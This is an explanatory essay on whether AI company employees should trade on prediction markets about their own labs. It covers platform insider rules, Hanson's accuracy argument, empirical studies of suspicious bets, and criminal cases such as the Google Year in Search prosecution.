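# Whether AI lab employees should trade on prediction markets about their own labs

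## How prediction markets work and what their rules say about insiders

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. People bet on elections, sport, the weather, military operations and the AI industry, including when a company will release its next model. Some employees of AI companies know the answer in advance. The main argument for letting them trade is that their knowledge makes the price more accurate. The arguments against are that they owe their employer confidentiality, that the people they trade with lose money, and that some of them can influence the outcome.

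Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows that a new model will launch on 20 May. A public site lists a contract on whether the company will release the model by 31 May, priced at 30%. Bets on model releases usually take this form, called a deadline contract, which covers every date up to the deadline. A "Yes" share costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the model comes out in time, and nothing otherwise. A "No" share costs about 70 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. If the engineer buys 1,000 Yes shares and the launch goes ahead, $300 becomes $1,000. The $700 profit comes from the holders of the No shares. An engineer who knew that the launch had slipped to June could buy No instead and make about 30 cents a share.

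Scott Alexander, in a FAQ on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the link between price and probability by what traders do when the two differ. Someone who believes that an event has probability *p*, and who pays a price *q* for a share, expects to gain *p* − *q*. A trader who believes the probability is 90% expects to gain 60 cents on a share priced at 30 cents, so the trader buys. Each purchase pushes the price up, and the trader keeps buying until it reaches 90 cents. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells, which pushes it down. For the engineer, *p* is close to 1, because only a last-minute delay could lose the bet. Shares are therefore worth buying at almost any price below a dollar, and with enough money the engineer would push the price close to a dollar.

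Actual prices are less accurate than this. Alexander lists several reasons traders leave errors uncorrected: fees, better returns in the stock market, the chance that the site goes bust or settles the question wrongly, and caps on stakes, such as the $850 limit on the American site PredictIt. A single trader can also easily move the price in a small market. As a test, Alexander bought $200 worth of a play-money contract on whether the founder of the site Manifold would face a felony charge, which raised the price from 5% to 95%. Within an hour, other traders had pushed it back to 5%. They had good reason to think the purchase was baseless, but a purchase by someone with real knowledge would have looked much the same. An insider's trade has a lasting effect on the price only if the insider has enough money to outlast the traders who doubt it, or if those traders guess why someone is buying.

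### Real money, play money and scores

What the engineer can gain, and from whom, depends on the site. Polymarket and Kalshi take real money and together handle roughly 85% to 95% of all prediction-market volume, according to the Miami Herald's *Kalshi imposes stark new rule for certain traders* (2026). Kalshi is a federally supervised American exchange that checks its customers' identities. Polymarket runs two venues. The older one operates offshore and records every trade on a public blockchain, where anyone can see which wallet addresses hold which contracts. The newer one, Polymarket US, came about after the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, cleared Polymarket to operate there in November 2025, according to yyctrader's *Polymarket Tightens Insider Trading Rules*. Most of the company's trading was still offshore in March 2026,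 according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

Manifold runs on mana, a play money that users cannot exchange for cash. The site gives new users 1,000 mana each, sells them more if they want it, and expects them to compete for prestige and a sense of progress. Under the terms in Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022), users could redeem mana as donations to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, so a successful insider could at that time direct real money to a cause. Manifold also lets any user create a market and decide how it resolves, so an employee can open a market on their own employer, trade in it and settle it.

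Metaculus says it has some similarities to a prediction market but is not one. Instead of buying anything, its users state a probability, revise it as often as they like, and receive a score once the answer is known. The site combines their forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. A single forecaster with private knowledge can therefore do less to improve the public forecast than a confident trader with enough money, who can move a market price a long way. If a hundred Metaculus users are near 30%, one forecast of 99% hardly shifts the median.

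Forecasters on Metaculus don't win money from one another, but their scores partly depend on how they compare with other forecasters. The site calls this comparison a peer score, and its FAQ gives the example of a question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster who says 80% throughout earns 96 points, one who says 60% and withdraws after three days earns 10, and one who joins on the second day and says 20% loses 106, so the three scores sum to zero.

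Metaculus awards money through tournaments, dividing a fixed prize pool according to performance. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) set a pool of $30,000 and averaged scores over the life of each question, so a correct forecast counted for more the earlier it was made. An entrant who knew an answer from the first day would take a larger share of the pool and leave less for the other entrants, although none of them had staked anything.

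### Inside information and insider trading

Inside information is nonpublic information that would change a contract's price and that a person has through their work or a confidential relationship. Lawyers call it material nonpublic information. The engineer's launch date qualifies because the company has not announced it, an announcement would raise the price from 30 cents towards a dollar, and the engineer learned it on the job.

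Insider trading is trading on inside information, and in ordinary speech the phrase implies a wrong. Kalshi's explanation for its users describes the common-sense version as taking money from people while misleading them into thinking that everyone has the same access to information. The legal question is narrower, because it depends on whether the trader breaches a duty. For an employee, the likely breach is misappropriation, which means using information for personal gain in breach of a duty owed to the person or company it came from. The law firm Proskauer argues that it should not matter whether the instrument is called a security, a swap or an event contract. It also argues that an employer's failure to mention prediction markets in its policies does not protect employees, because confidentiality agreements and common-law duties still apply.

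Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* gives examples that show how much the duty matters. A halftime dancer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and learns the playlist in rehearsal may not trade on it. Someone who sits in a park near the same stadium and overhears how long the national anthem runs may trade, even though hardly anyone else knows. An amateur meteorologist may trade on a private forecast built from public data. The engineer is in the same position as the dancer, while an outsider who spots the name of an unreleased model in publicly posted software is in the same position as the person in the park.

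### The rules of the four sites

The sites' rules differ in age as well as content. Polymarket announced its current rules for both venues in March 2026. Kalshi's *Stopping insider trading*, as it stood in May 2026, sets out the company's general policy. Kalshi added to that policy the employer checks described in Boston 25 News' *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (2026). Metaculus's closest thing to a rule on insiders is in its general competition rules (2025), and Manifold's is in the community FAQ of 2022.

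| Site | What it forbids | To whom the rule applies | Enforcement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, offshore venue | Trading on confidential information in breach of a duty; trading on illegal tips; trading by people able to affect the outcome | All users | Public trade records, bans on wallet addresses, referral to law enforcement | 23 March 2026 |
| Polymarket US | The same, and trading at the direction of someone able to affect the outcome | All users | Real-time surveillance, fines, suspension, termination, referral to authorities | 23 March 2026; page as of April 2026 |
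| Kalshi | Insider trading; trading by anyone able to influence the result | All users, with advance blocks on some groups | Identity checks, frozen accounts, surrender of profits, fines, suspensions and bans, reports to the CFTC | Policy as of May 2026; employer checks from 9 June 2026 |
| Manifold | No ban in the community FAQ, which encouraged insider trading within the employer's disclosure policies | All users | Loss of reputation for colluding with a market's creator | September 2022 |
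| Metaculus | No clause on confidential information in the competition rules | Staff of Metaculus and its partners, with their families and households, may not compete | Disqualification | 13 June 2025 |

Polymarket's public stance has changed the most. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, welcomed traders who know more than the rest of the market. That makes sense if a prediction market's main product is the information in its prices, as the law paper *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (August 2026) describes it. Polymarket's March 2026 rules exclude a large class of these traders, though the company presented the rules as a clarification rather than a change of mind. The two positions are closer than they look, because well-informed people with no duty of confidentiality, such as the meteorologist in Polymarket's own example, can still trade.

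Whether the first ban applies to an employee depends on what the employer allows, because Polymarket forbids the trade on the grounds that it would violate a duty to someone else. If an AI company told its staff that they could trade on launch dates, doing so would not breach a duty to the company, and the first ban would not apply. The ban on people who can affect the outcome would still apply, because it does not depend on secrecy or consent. It clearly covers an executive who sets the launch date, but it is harder to tell how junior an employee it covers. A tester whose findings could delay a release has some influence over a deadline contract, and Polymarket's published examples do not settle that case. They concern a candidate who might leave a race and a campaign worker acting on the candidate's encouragement.

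The two Polymarket venues differ more in enforcement than in the wording of their rules. On the American exchange, the company can fine a customer, and the National Futures Association, the futures industry's self-regulatory body, helps with surveillance and investigations. Offshore, the company can ban a wallet address, but the owner can open another. Public trade records help to offset this, and traders are not guaranteed anonymity. Federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 over trades on Polymarket. That month, Kalshi's policy page still said "No rules exist" for unregulated platforms, which was out of date for Polymarket's offshore site, although that site did have weaker powers to enforce its rules.

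Kalshi's general ban already covered engineers at AI companies, but the people it screened out in advance were mainly political figures and sports professionals, along with those barred from trading by law. The June measures extend this screening to employees of ordinary companies. Kalshi now scores each new market for its risk of insider trading or manipulation. The criteria include whether the market concerns a new product release and whether the result depends on a decision by one person or an "opaque group with broad discretion" (The Washington Times, 2026). A contract on a model launch meets both criteria. In high-scoring markets, customers must name their employer on an online form before they trade, a requirement that took effect immediately (Quartz, 2026). According to the Miami Herald, Kalshi gave the example of a Google employee who tries to trade on a Google market and is automatically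 restricted.

Polymarket has a narrow ban, which forbids staff to trade on confidential information. Kalshi's screening, in the markets it flags, comes close to a blanket ban, which forbids staff to make any trade on contracts about their employer. It can shut out a Google employee who knows nothing about the product in question, but it has the advantage that nobody has to prove what a trader knew.

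The form is the weak point because Kalshi does not verify the answers unless it opens a formal investigation, so a trader who lies about their job can get through. It is also unclear how the company uses honest answers. Boston 25 News reported that Kalshi would consult the employment information only if it saw suspicious activity, but also quoted the company as saying that it screens out presumptive insiders before they place a trade. Kalshi credits its new tools with stopping at least 100 potential insider trades, but that figure doesn't show how many went through, and some did. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* (2026) describes a campaign worker who traded on a race they were involved in, despite a monitoring programme that Kalshi had announced in May. That worker's name was in public election filings, whereas AI companies publish no comparable list of their staff.

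Kalshi relies on pattern detection and tips to catch insiders after they trade. Its published case most similar to that of an AI company's employee involves a video editor for a popular YouTube streamer who bet on markets about the streamer's videos. Kalshi's systems flagged the editor for winning almost every bet at long odds, and other users noticed too. Kalshi imposed a five-year ban and what it calls a "10× financial penalty". An engineer who places one moderate bet on one launch would be much harder to detect this way than someone who bets often and always wins.

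Manifold's community FAQ took the opposite position from both exchanges, saying that insider trading was "not only allowed, but encouraged" because the purpose of a prediction market is to bring out hidden information. Isaac King compiled the FAQ, which was among the site's own documents in September 2022. Its example was an employee who knows what their company is about to decide. A sentence in brackets made the permission subject to the company's policies on disclosing internal information, which removes most of it for anyone under a strict confidentiality agreement. The trade itself can also disclose information, because Manifold has shown each user's trades on their profile since June 2022. A large purchase by a known employee of an AI company is therefore a public hint.

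The 2022 text is good evidence of Manifold's early culture but a weak guide to its present rules. By April 2026, the site's official FAQ referred users to separate Community Guidelines on moderation and account rules. The site has handled at least one employer's objection informally. In a discussion attached to Manifold's post about a leaked statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, someone with moderator powers recalled a request from an employee of a large technology company. The employee had created a market on what the company would do, and the boss wanted it deleted. The moderator hid the market from public listings and told the employee to cancel it.

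Metaculus's FAQ, general competition rules and Bridgewater contest rules do not explicitly address confidential information. This does not amount to permission to use it, because entrants also accept the site's Terms of Use and all applicable laws, and Metaculus may remove anyone it believes has cheated, a term the competition rules do not define. The scoring rewards people for reporting what they believe, so an employee who knew a confidential launch date would score well by using it in a tournament.

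Two other Metaculus provisions affect insiders indirectly. The site bars employees of its partners, including a competition's sponsors, from competing, whether or not they have inside information. If an AI company sponsored a tournament, its own staff would be ineligible, but the staff of a rival that sponsored nothing could still enter. Under the site's guidelines, authors should also avoid questions that could give a sufficiently motivated forecaster a reason to do something illegal or harmful to change the answer. This wouldn't exclude most questions about product launch dates, because delaying a launch is usually neither illegal nor harmful.

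## The case for letting them trade: more accurate forecasts

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years, thinks Polymarket and Kalshi are wrong to shut insiders out. "You want them trading," he says in Roytburg's *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (2026). He reasons that these markets exist to produce accurate prices, and that the chance of a profit leads insiders, who have the best information, to reveal it by trading.

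The case for letting employees trade assumes that prediction markets, unlike the stock market, exist mainly to produce accurate forecasts. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that American regulators decided about a century ago that having more people buy stocks mattered more than accurate stock prices, so they barred company officials from trading. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* similarly distinguishes securities markets, which direct capital to businesses and hold households' retirement savings, from prediction markets, which do neither. Hanson concedes that prediction market exchanges probably care more about trading volume than accuracy.

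Hanson (2007) observes in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that a firm's employees know the answers to its most important questions, such as when each project will finish. They guard this knowledge because it gives them an advantage over their colleagues. A manager who simply asks for it may get a lie and have no way to tell.

Licon (2026), in *Prediction Markets Reward Insider Trading. They Should*, builds on Hanson's remark to him that stock markets punish insider trading and prediction markets reward it. Licon, a philosopher, argues that most of what anyone knows comes from the testimony of people better placed to know, so it matters what those people gain by speaking. A used-car seller who knows that a car is a lemon gains by keeping quiet, while a geologist who correctly predicts an eruption gains acclaim and perhaps a better job. A prediction market is supposed to reward insiders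 for revealing what they know, as the geologist is rewarded, and the public benefits too. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026), a post by legal scholars on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, stresses that everyone can use the resulting forecast, including people who never trade.

The comparison with testimony is imperfect because a geologist wants the widest possible audience, while an insider wants to buy as many shares as possible before anyone notices and the price rises. The insider's information comes out only because large purchases are hard to make without moving the price.

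Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to keep their secrets, and in 2007 he proposed letting each firm decide whether its insiders could trade. But he opposes a general duty on everyone to help keep those secrets. He argues that a law barring government employees from prediction markets should, to be consistent, also bar them from talking to reporters. By this reasoning, an AI company could forbid its staff to trade, but the rest of society would have no special reason to forbid it on the company's behalf.

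### What an accurate trade earns, and who pays

Hanson also designed a way to pay for information directly. Under his logarithmic market scoring rule, people trade with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and raises its price with each purchase. Someone who moves the price of a Yes share from *p*₀ to *p*₁ ends up with:

- *b* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the event happens
- *b* ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it doesn't

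Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *b* is a number the operator chooses. The larger *b* is, the more money it takes to move the price.

Suppose the contract trades at 0.30, with *b* set to 100, and the engineer who knows the launch date buys until the price reaches 0.90. The engineer gets about 304 shares for about 195 units. If the model launches in time, the shares pay 304 units, for a profit of 100 × ln 3, or about 110. The forecast's squared error, which is the square of the gap between the price and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), falls from 0.49 to 0.01. If the launch slips past the deadline, the engineer loses the 195 units and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.81.

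The possible loss gives the engineer a reason not to push the price beyond their true estimate. If they are 90% sure of the launch, moving the price from 0.90 to 0.99 would be a bad bet, because they would gain about 10 more units if the launch went ahead but lose another 230 if it didn't.

If the operator opened the market at 0.30 and nobody else traded, the operator pays the engineer's whole 110 units. This subsidy is capped at about 120 units, which the operator would lose if the engineer pushed the price all the way to 1. If the market instead opened at 0.50 and earlier traders wrongly pushed it down to 0.30, those traders lose about 51 of the 110 units and the operator loses the other 59. An order book, which Polymarket uses, matches buyers with sellers and has no such built-in subsidy, so the insider's profit comes from the other traders.

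The subsidised design may also produce better forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the scoring rule with a continuous double auction, a standard form of order book, and found the scoring rule more accurate, especially on questions with little trading.

### Who makes the prices accurate

The evidence that markets forecast well is fairly strong. Hanson wrote in 2007 that in every known field comparison, speculative markets had done at least as well as the rival method. For instance, orange juice futures improved on the National Weather Service's forecasts, and a market in corporate sales beat the official company forecast. More recently, Gomez-Cram reported in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prediction markets had correctly called 78% of companies' earnings results one day before they were announced, against 62% for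 analysts. None of these comparisons shows how much of the accuracy came from insiders.

Gomez-Cram, a finance professor at London Business School, and his colleagues came closer in a separate 2026 paper on Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025. Their data covered 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trades. To tell skill from luck, they simulated the trading of each account with trades in at least ten events 10,000 times. They kept the market, size, price and timing of every trade and randomised only whether the account bought or sold, flipping all the trades on one event together so that related bets stayed related. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat more than 95% of its simulated profits.

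By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled. Their trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, so the researchers credited them with most price discovery, the process by which new information gets into a price. Some accounts will pass a 95% threshold by luck, but 44% of the skilled accounts passed again on events the researchers had set aside, compared with about 10% of skilled managers in studies of mutual funds.

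*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains why these accounts may not be the insiders in Hanson's argument. The test can't distinguish someone who trades on secrets from someone who is good at pricing basketball bets. It also excludes the most typical insider, who knows one thing and bets once, because it only covers accounts that have traded on at least ten events.

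Gomez-Cram and his colleagues looked for those people with a different method. They flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders because the accounts were new, concentrated on a single event, went quiet after it resolved, and exceeded set levels of volume and profit. The method appears to have worked at least once. Three of the flagged accounts had bet on the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the profit on the largest matched, to the dollar, the figure in a federal indictment of a soldier. But nobody knows what share of the 1,950 were insiders. The finding about price discovery therefore supports letting well-informed people trade, and provides much less evidence about people who trade on their employers' secrets.

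In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for bets that were unusually large, profitable, well timed and one-sided. They flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, found that 69.9% of them won, and estimated the abnormal profits at $143 million over two years. Selecting for profitable bets accounts for some of that win rate. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge they can't rule out coincidence. They also think $143 million is too low, because the screen excluded bets under $500 and would miss insiders who kept their stakes small.

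Where insiders do seem to trade, they mostly bet on dates. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved deadline contracts. That percentage sounds more precise than it is, because it comes from an inventory of only eight publicly reported episodes, introduced in *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026). A plausible explanation for the pattern is that the price of a deadline contract tends to fall as days pass and nothing happens, so someone who knows the date can often buy Yes shares cheaply just before the event.

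Nechepurenko also tried to measure how much information leaked into these prices. His score is the share of a contract's total price move, from opening price to final outcome, that happened before the public learned of the event. He could calculate it for only one of the 32 markets in the inventory, on whether American regulators would approve Bitcoin funds, and the score was about 1%.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI launches

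The evidence from AI companies is mostly suspected insider trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report on an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. The bets concerned the release dates of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and the ChatGPT browser, and Sam Altman's position as OpenAI's chief executive. Two days after the company ousted Altman in November 2023, someone with a new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from that wallet again.

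The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The bets on GPT-5.2 were smaller. The Information reported that, in the week or so before the model's release, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

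Similar patterns have appeared at other technology companies. According to The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang's Nvidia Return* (2026), the analytics firm Bubblemaps found 16 newly funded accounts that made about $350,000 betting on Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia. Public records confirm individual bets but don't show that anyone had inside information.

That caveat applies to the OpenAI bets too. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, but it has not said which trades were involved. The thirteen new wallets could belong to thirteen employees, one employee, or people who had all seen the same rumour or the same clue in public software. The $309,486 counts only money on the winning side. Judging how unusual the cluster was would require knowing how many new wallets bet the other way and how often similar clusters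 form around predicted launches that don't happen.

During the 2026 midterm elections, a trader's bets that looked like insider trading seemed less suspicious on closer inspection. The New York Times reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had flagged the trader's large, profitable bets on two Senate races, placed before the release of favourable polls. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, written for the news site The Block, Abrams (2026) examined the trader's linked wallets and found a long history of big, risky trades. The trader may also have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race ten minutes after the poll came out, and had bet on the Michigan race while pollsters were still interviewing voters. Someone who knew a poll's results in advance would probably sell after its publication moved the price, but this trader held until election day. Two experts who reviewed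 the findings said the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

Abrams could do this because the trader had a history to examine. If a wallet first appears before a launch and is used for only one bet, there is much less to check, so it is harder to clear the owner or build a case against them.

To judge whether bets from the flagged wallets improved the forecast, we need to know how far they moved the price and how long before the launch they did so. Profits and stakes are a poor guide to this, and even proof that OpenAI staff owned the wallets would not settle it.

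### Whether the other traders would stay

On an order book, insiders can profit only if someone loses to them. Ordinary traders' losses to people who know more, called adverse selection, can drive them out of the market. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, an essay from April 2026, compares informed traders to sharks and uninformed traders to fish. The uninformed traders' money attracts the informed ones. If uninformed traders come to feel that the market is rigged, they leave, and informed traders lose their reward for revealing information.

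Hanson usually replies that people who don't know much should leave the market. He tells his students that a poker player who can't spot the fool at the table is the fool, and should leave the game. Fewer people would then trade, but prices would be more accurate. In the 2007 paper he argued that a prediction market needs only enough volume to attract a few people with relevant information.

Another reply, in Blockworks' *Let insiders trade*, is that the losers have no real complaint, because someone has to lose in a zero-sum game and a person who is wrong gets a better price by selling to a buyer who knows they are wrong. This is true of a single sale, but it overlooks ordinary traders as a group. Fees aside, they come out even when they trade only with each other, and an insider takes money out of the group.

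Hanson's own reasoning gives cause to doubt that prices would stay accurate if uninformed traders left. In the Cato interview, he explains why attempts to manipulate a market tend to fail by dividing traders into sheep, who trade for reasons other than information, and wolves, who know something. More sheep attract more wolves, whose trades make the price more accurate. By the same logic, if insiders frighten off the sheep, fewer wolves will come. If the only trader left is a well-informed employee, there is nobody to trade with and the market produces no useful price.

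Hanson's two positions are consistent if someone subsidizes the market. Under the scoring rule, the engineer can earn 110 units even if every other trader has left. Hanson has long wanted the people who need a forecast to pay for it, but he acknowledges that Kalshi and Polymarket get most of their revenue from people who trade for fun or to hedge risks. Until someone funds a market on an AI company's launch dates, the objection is a serious one.

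Hanson's 2007 paper proposes another remedy, making well-informed traders announce each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour. If an engineer had to post "I will buy 300 Yes shares at noon," other traders would have time to withdraw their cheap offers. This would protect them and put the information into the price, but would remove most of the profit meant to attract the engineer.

So far there is little sign that traders are leaving prediction markets overall. Gomez-Cram cites reports that trading volume rose 130-fold from 2024 to 2025, a period in which Mitts and Ofir found many suspicious trades. But Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) estimates that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. People who bet on football have no reason to worry about trading by OpenAI engineers,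 so total volume could keep growing even as traders left the small markets on AI launches.

### What a day or two of warning is worth

The browser bets came within 40 hours of the launch. Suppose a contract had been open for 30 days at a steady 0.30 when an insider moved it to 0.90 for the last 40 hours. The final forecast would look very accurate, but the average squared error over the whole period would fall only from 0.49 to about 0.46. Hanson's scoring rule pays the same 110 units for this correction whether the insider makes it a month ahead or an hour ahead, so the main incentive to hurry is the fear that somebody else will trade first.

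The problem is more serious by Hanson's own standard, which is that information is valuable when it affects decisions. Two days' notice of a new model could help a developer about to commit to the old one, or a competitor choosing its own launch date, but it would do little for a government, a school or a safety researcher planning around AI progress over several years. They need to know what the next models will be able to do, which a contract on a release date doesn't cover.

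Defenders can answer that employees often know more than a launch date, and know it earlier. If they were free to trade, they could bet months ahead on contracts with distant deadlines, or on more important questions, such as whether a company will abandon a project. How much earlier the market would get this information depends on when the company makes its decisions. If managers set a launch date only in the final week, employees can't reveal it any earlier.

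Ordinary traders also seem to need the most help with dates. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compared Polymarket prices for the same geopolitical conflict events under different deadlines. Only about one eighth of the information in those prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would happen at all. One day before 208 unscheduled events became public, the price was on the right side of 50% in just 56% of the cases with a contract trading, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions used for comparison. If AI launches are similar, which nobody has tested on this scale, an employee who knows the launch date has the information about timing that the price lacks.

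The same study gives reason to doubt that the knowledge would reach the public in time. Before the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, six new accounts bought shares that earned them about $1.2 million, and Mitts and Ofir consider them likely to have been informed. The contract for a strike by 28 February implied a probability of only 7% the day before, and only 17% when one of the accounts made its first purchase, 71 minutes before the news broke.

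Fan and colleagues also tested whether recent buying by any group of accounts, including new and very large ones, helped to predict an event within the next few days. It added nothing to what the current price already showed, so an outsider could not have got a better forecast by watching who was buying. Insiders may still have contributed, because the current price would already reflect any trade that had moved it.

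## The case against: confidentiality, law and conflicts of interest

Trading on inside information can be wrong even when it improves a forecast. It may break a promise to the employer, it may be a crime, and it gives the trader a financial interest in events they may be able to influence. These objections rest on different facts, so answering one may not answer the others.

### The promise to the employer

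AI companies tell staff about launch dates so they can do their jobs, and expect them to keep the dates confidential. An engineer who buys Yes shares on a coming launch breaks that trust both by profiting from the company's information and by revealing some of it, because the purchases push up a public price.

The second breach is awkward for defenders of insider trading, who argue that it makes hidden information public. The more a trade improves the forecast, the more of the employer's secret it gives away. If the engineer moves the contract from 30% to 90%, rivals learn that a launch is close and can bring their own announcements forward. A purchase too small for anyone to notice keeps the secret safe, but it benefits only the engineer.

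Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. According to Slashdot, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, had told staff earlier in the year that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", and gave Polymarket as an example. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, said company policy forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Wired called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

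OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name, how much money was involved, or whether any of the bets concerned a model launch.

The policy, as Wood described it, is a narrow ban and leaves the status of play money unclear. A confidentiality agreement might forbid trading with mana on Manifold even if the rule on personal gain did not.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any staff rule that mentions prediction markets. They may have internal rules, and their staff would owe them confidentiality either way. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to name prediction markets in their trading policies and to define confidential information broadly enough to cover product launches, platform rankings and cybersecurity incidents.

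### When a trade becomes a crime

An employer can dismiss or sue someone for breaking a promise, but prosecutors have to prove more than that. In the United States they have relied mainly on the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs derivatives. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a derivative as a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat.

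Prosecutors must first show that the Act covers the contract. They argue that event contracts are swaps, a type of derivative. The Act's definition of a swap includes contracts whose payout depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A contract on a model launch should meet this test more easily than many others, because a launch affects the company's revenue and its competitors' plans.

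Prosecutors must then show fraud. Section 6(c)(1) of the Act forbids manipulative or deceptive devices in connection with swaps. Under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, that ban covers schemes to defraud (paragraph (a)(1)) and conduct that operates as a fraud (paragraph (a)(3)).

A trade on inside information is fraudulent when it breaches a duty. Suppose an employer trusts an engineer with a launch date for the company's purposes, and the engineer secretly uses it for personal profit while appearing loyal. Under the misappropriation theory, the engineer has deceived the employer. The traders who sold the Yes shares too cheaply lose money, but the case does not depend on the engineer owing them a duty.

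Trading on superior knowledge is lawful in commodities markets unless it involves a breach of duty or some other deception. These markets exist partly so that businesses can protect themselves against price changes, and businesses usually know things that other traders don't. A grain company about to place a huge order may buy wheat futures first, without telling the seller why. If it had to announce its plans, the price would rise before it could protect itself. Stock markets are different because a company's executives owe duties to its shareholders, who may be the people they trade with. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011, it deliberately left traders free to use nonpublic information they had obtained lawfully.

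In the case of Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier who allegedly bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, a judge has already restricted an argument that an employee might make, that trading breaches no duty if they have told nobody anything. According to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), prosecutors say that he spent about $33,934 on Yes shares and made a profit of about $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection in his trial, the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market, began on 7 December 2026.

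Van Dyke's lawyer says that Van Dyke never disclosed details of the operation and so complied with his nondisclosure agreements. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that Judge Margaret Garnett barred the defence team from presenting this to jurors as a defence to insider trading. A court could reject the same argument from an AI company's employee, because a duty of confidentiality can cover using information as well as repeating it.

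Garnett left open until trial whether the contracts were swaps, and the answer could decide three of the five charges. Appeals courts have already ruled on what counts as a swap, in ways that may not favour the government. Tupikova (2026) reports in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* that prosecutors argue contracts on Maduro's capture are "inherently economic" and qualify as swaps even under the test used by one of those courts, the Sixth Circuit.

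Prosecutors also use wire fraud charges, which can apply even if the trade didn't involve a swap. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors try to show that the information was commercially valuable to the employer. A launch date may well have such value, because a company can lose publicity and customers if a rival learns it early.

### The Google engineer's bets on search rankings

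The most relevant criminal case for AI company staff concerns a Google engineer, although he allegedly bet on search rankings rather than AI models. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against the engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian citizen living in Switzerland. The details of his trading that follow are all allegations.

Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the year's most searched people and topics. Polymarket had contracts on who would come first and who would reach the top five. According to the Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo looked up the data in an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. He had certified that he understood Google confidentiality and ethics policies. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, he risked about $2,754,092 under the name AlphaRaccoon and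 made about $1.2 million.

Debevoise adds that the bets covered 25 outcomes, and that the account moved about 5 million units of a digital currency to another wallet after the markets resolved. Some of the money then went to a service that advertises ways to hide who owns funds. The AlphaRaccoon name disappeared from the account after people online began to suspect a Google insider.

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. In a parallel civil suit, the CFTC is asking for restitution, surrender of the profits, fines and a trading ban.

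On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again quoting Wired, reports that they did not directly deny that he had profited from internal information. They argued that his bets were gambling rather than swaps, and that a definition of swaps broad enough to include them would also include a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match. They also argued that the search data had no commercial value to Google, and that American law didn't apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign platform.

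The first two arguments would be weaker in a case about a model launch, because a company's revenue depends far more directly on when it releases a product than on which celebrity tops a list. Google's own interest in the list is less obvious, which may be why prosecutors took care to explain it. They say the list's coordinated release attracts users, press coverage and advertisers, and that early disclosure would reduce its value.

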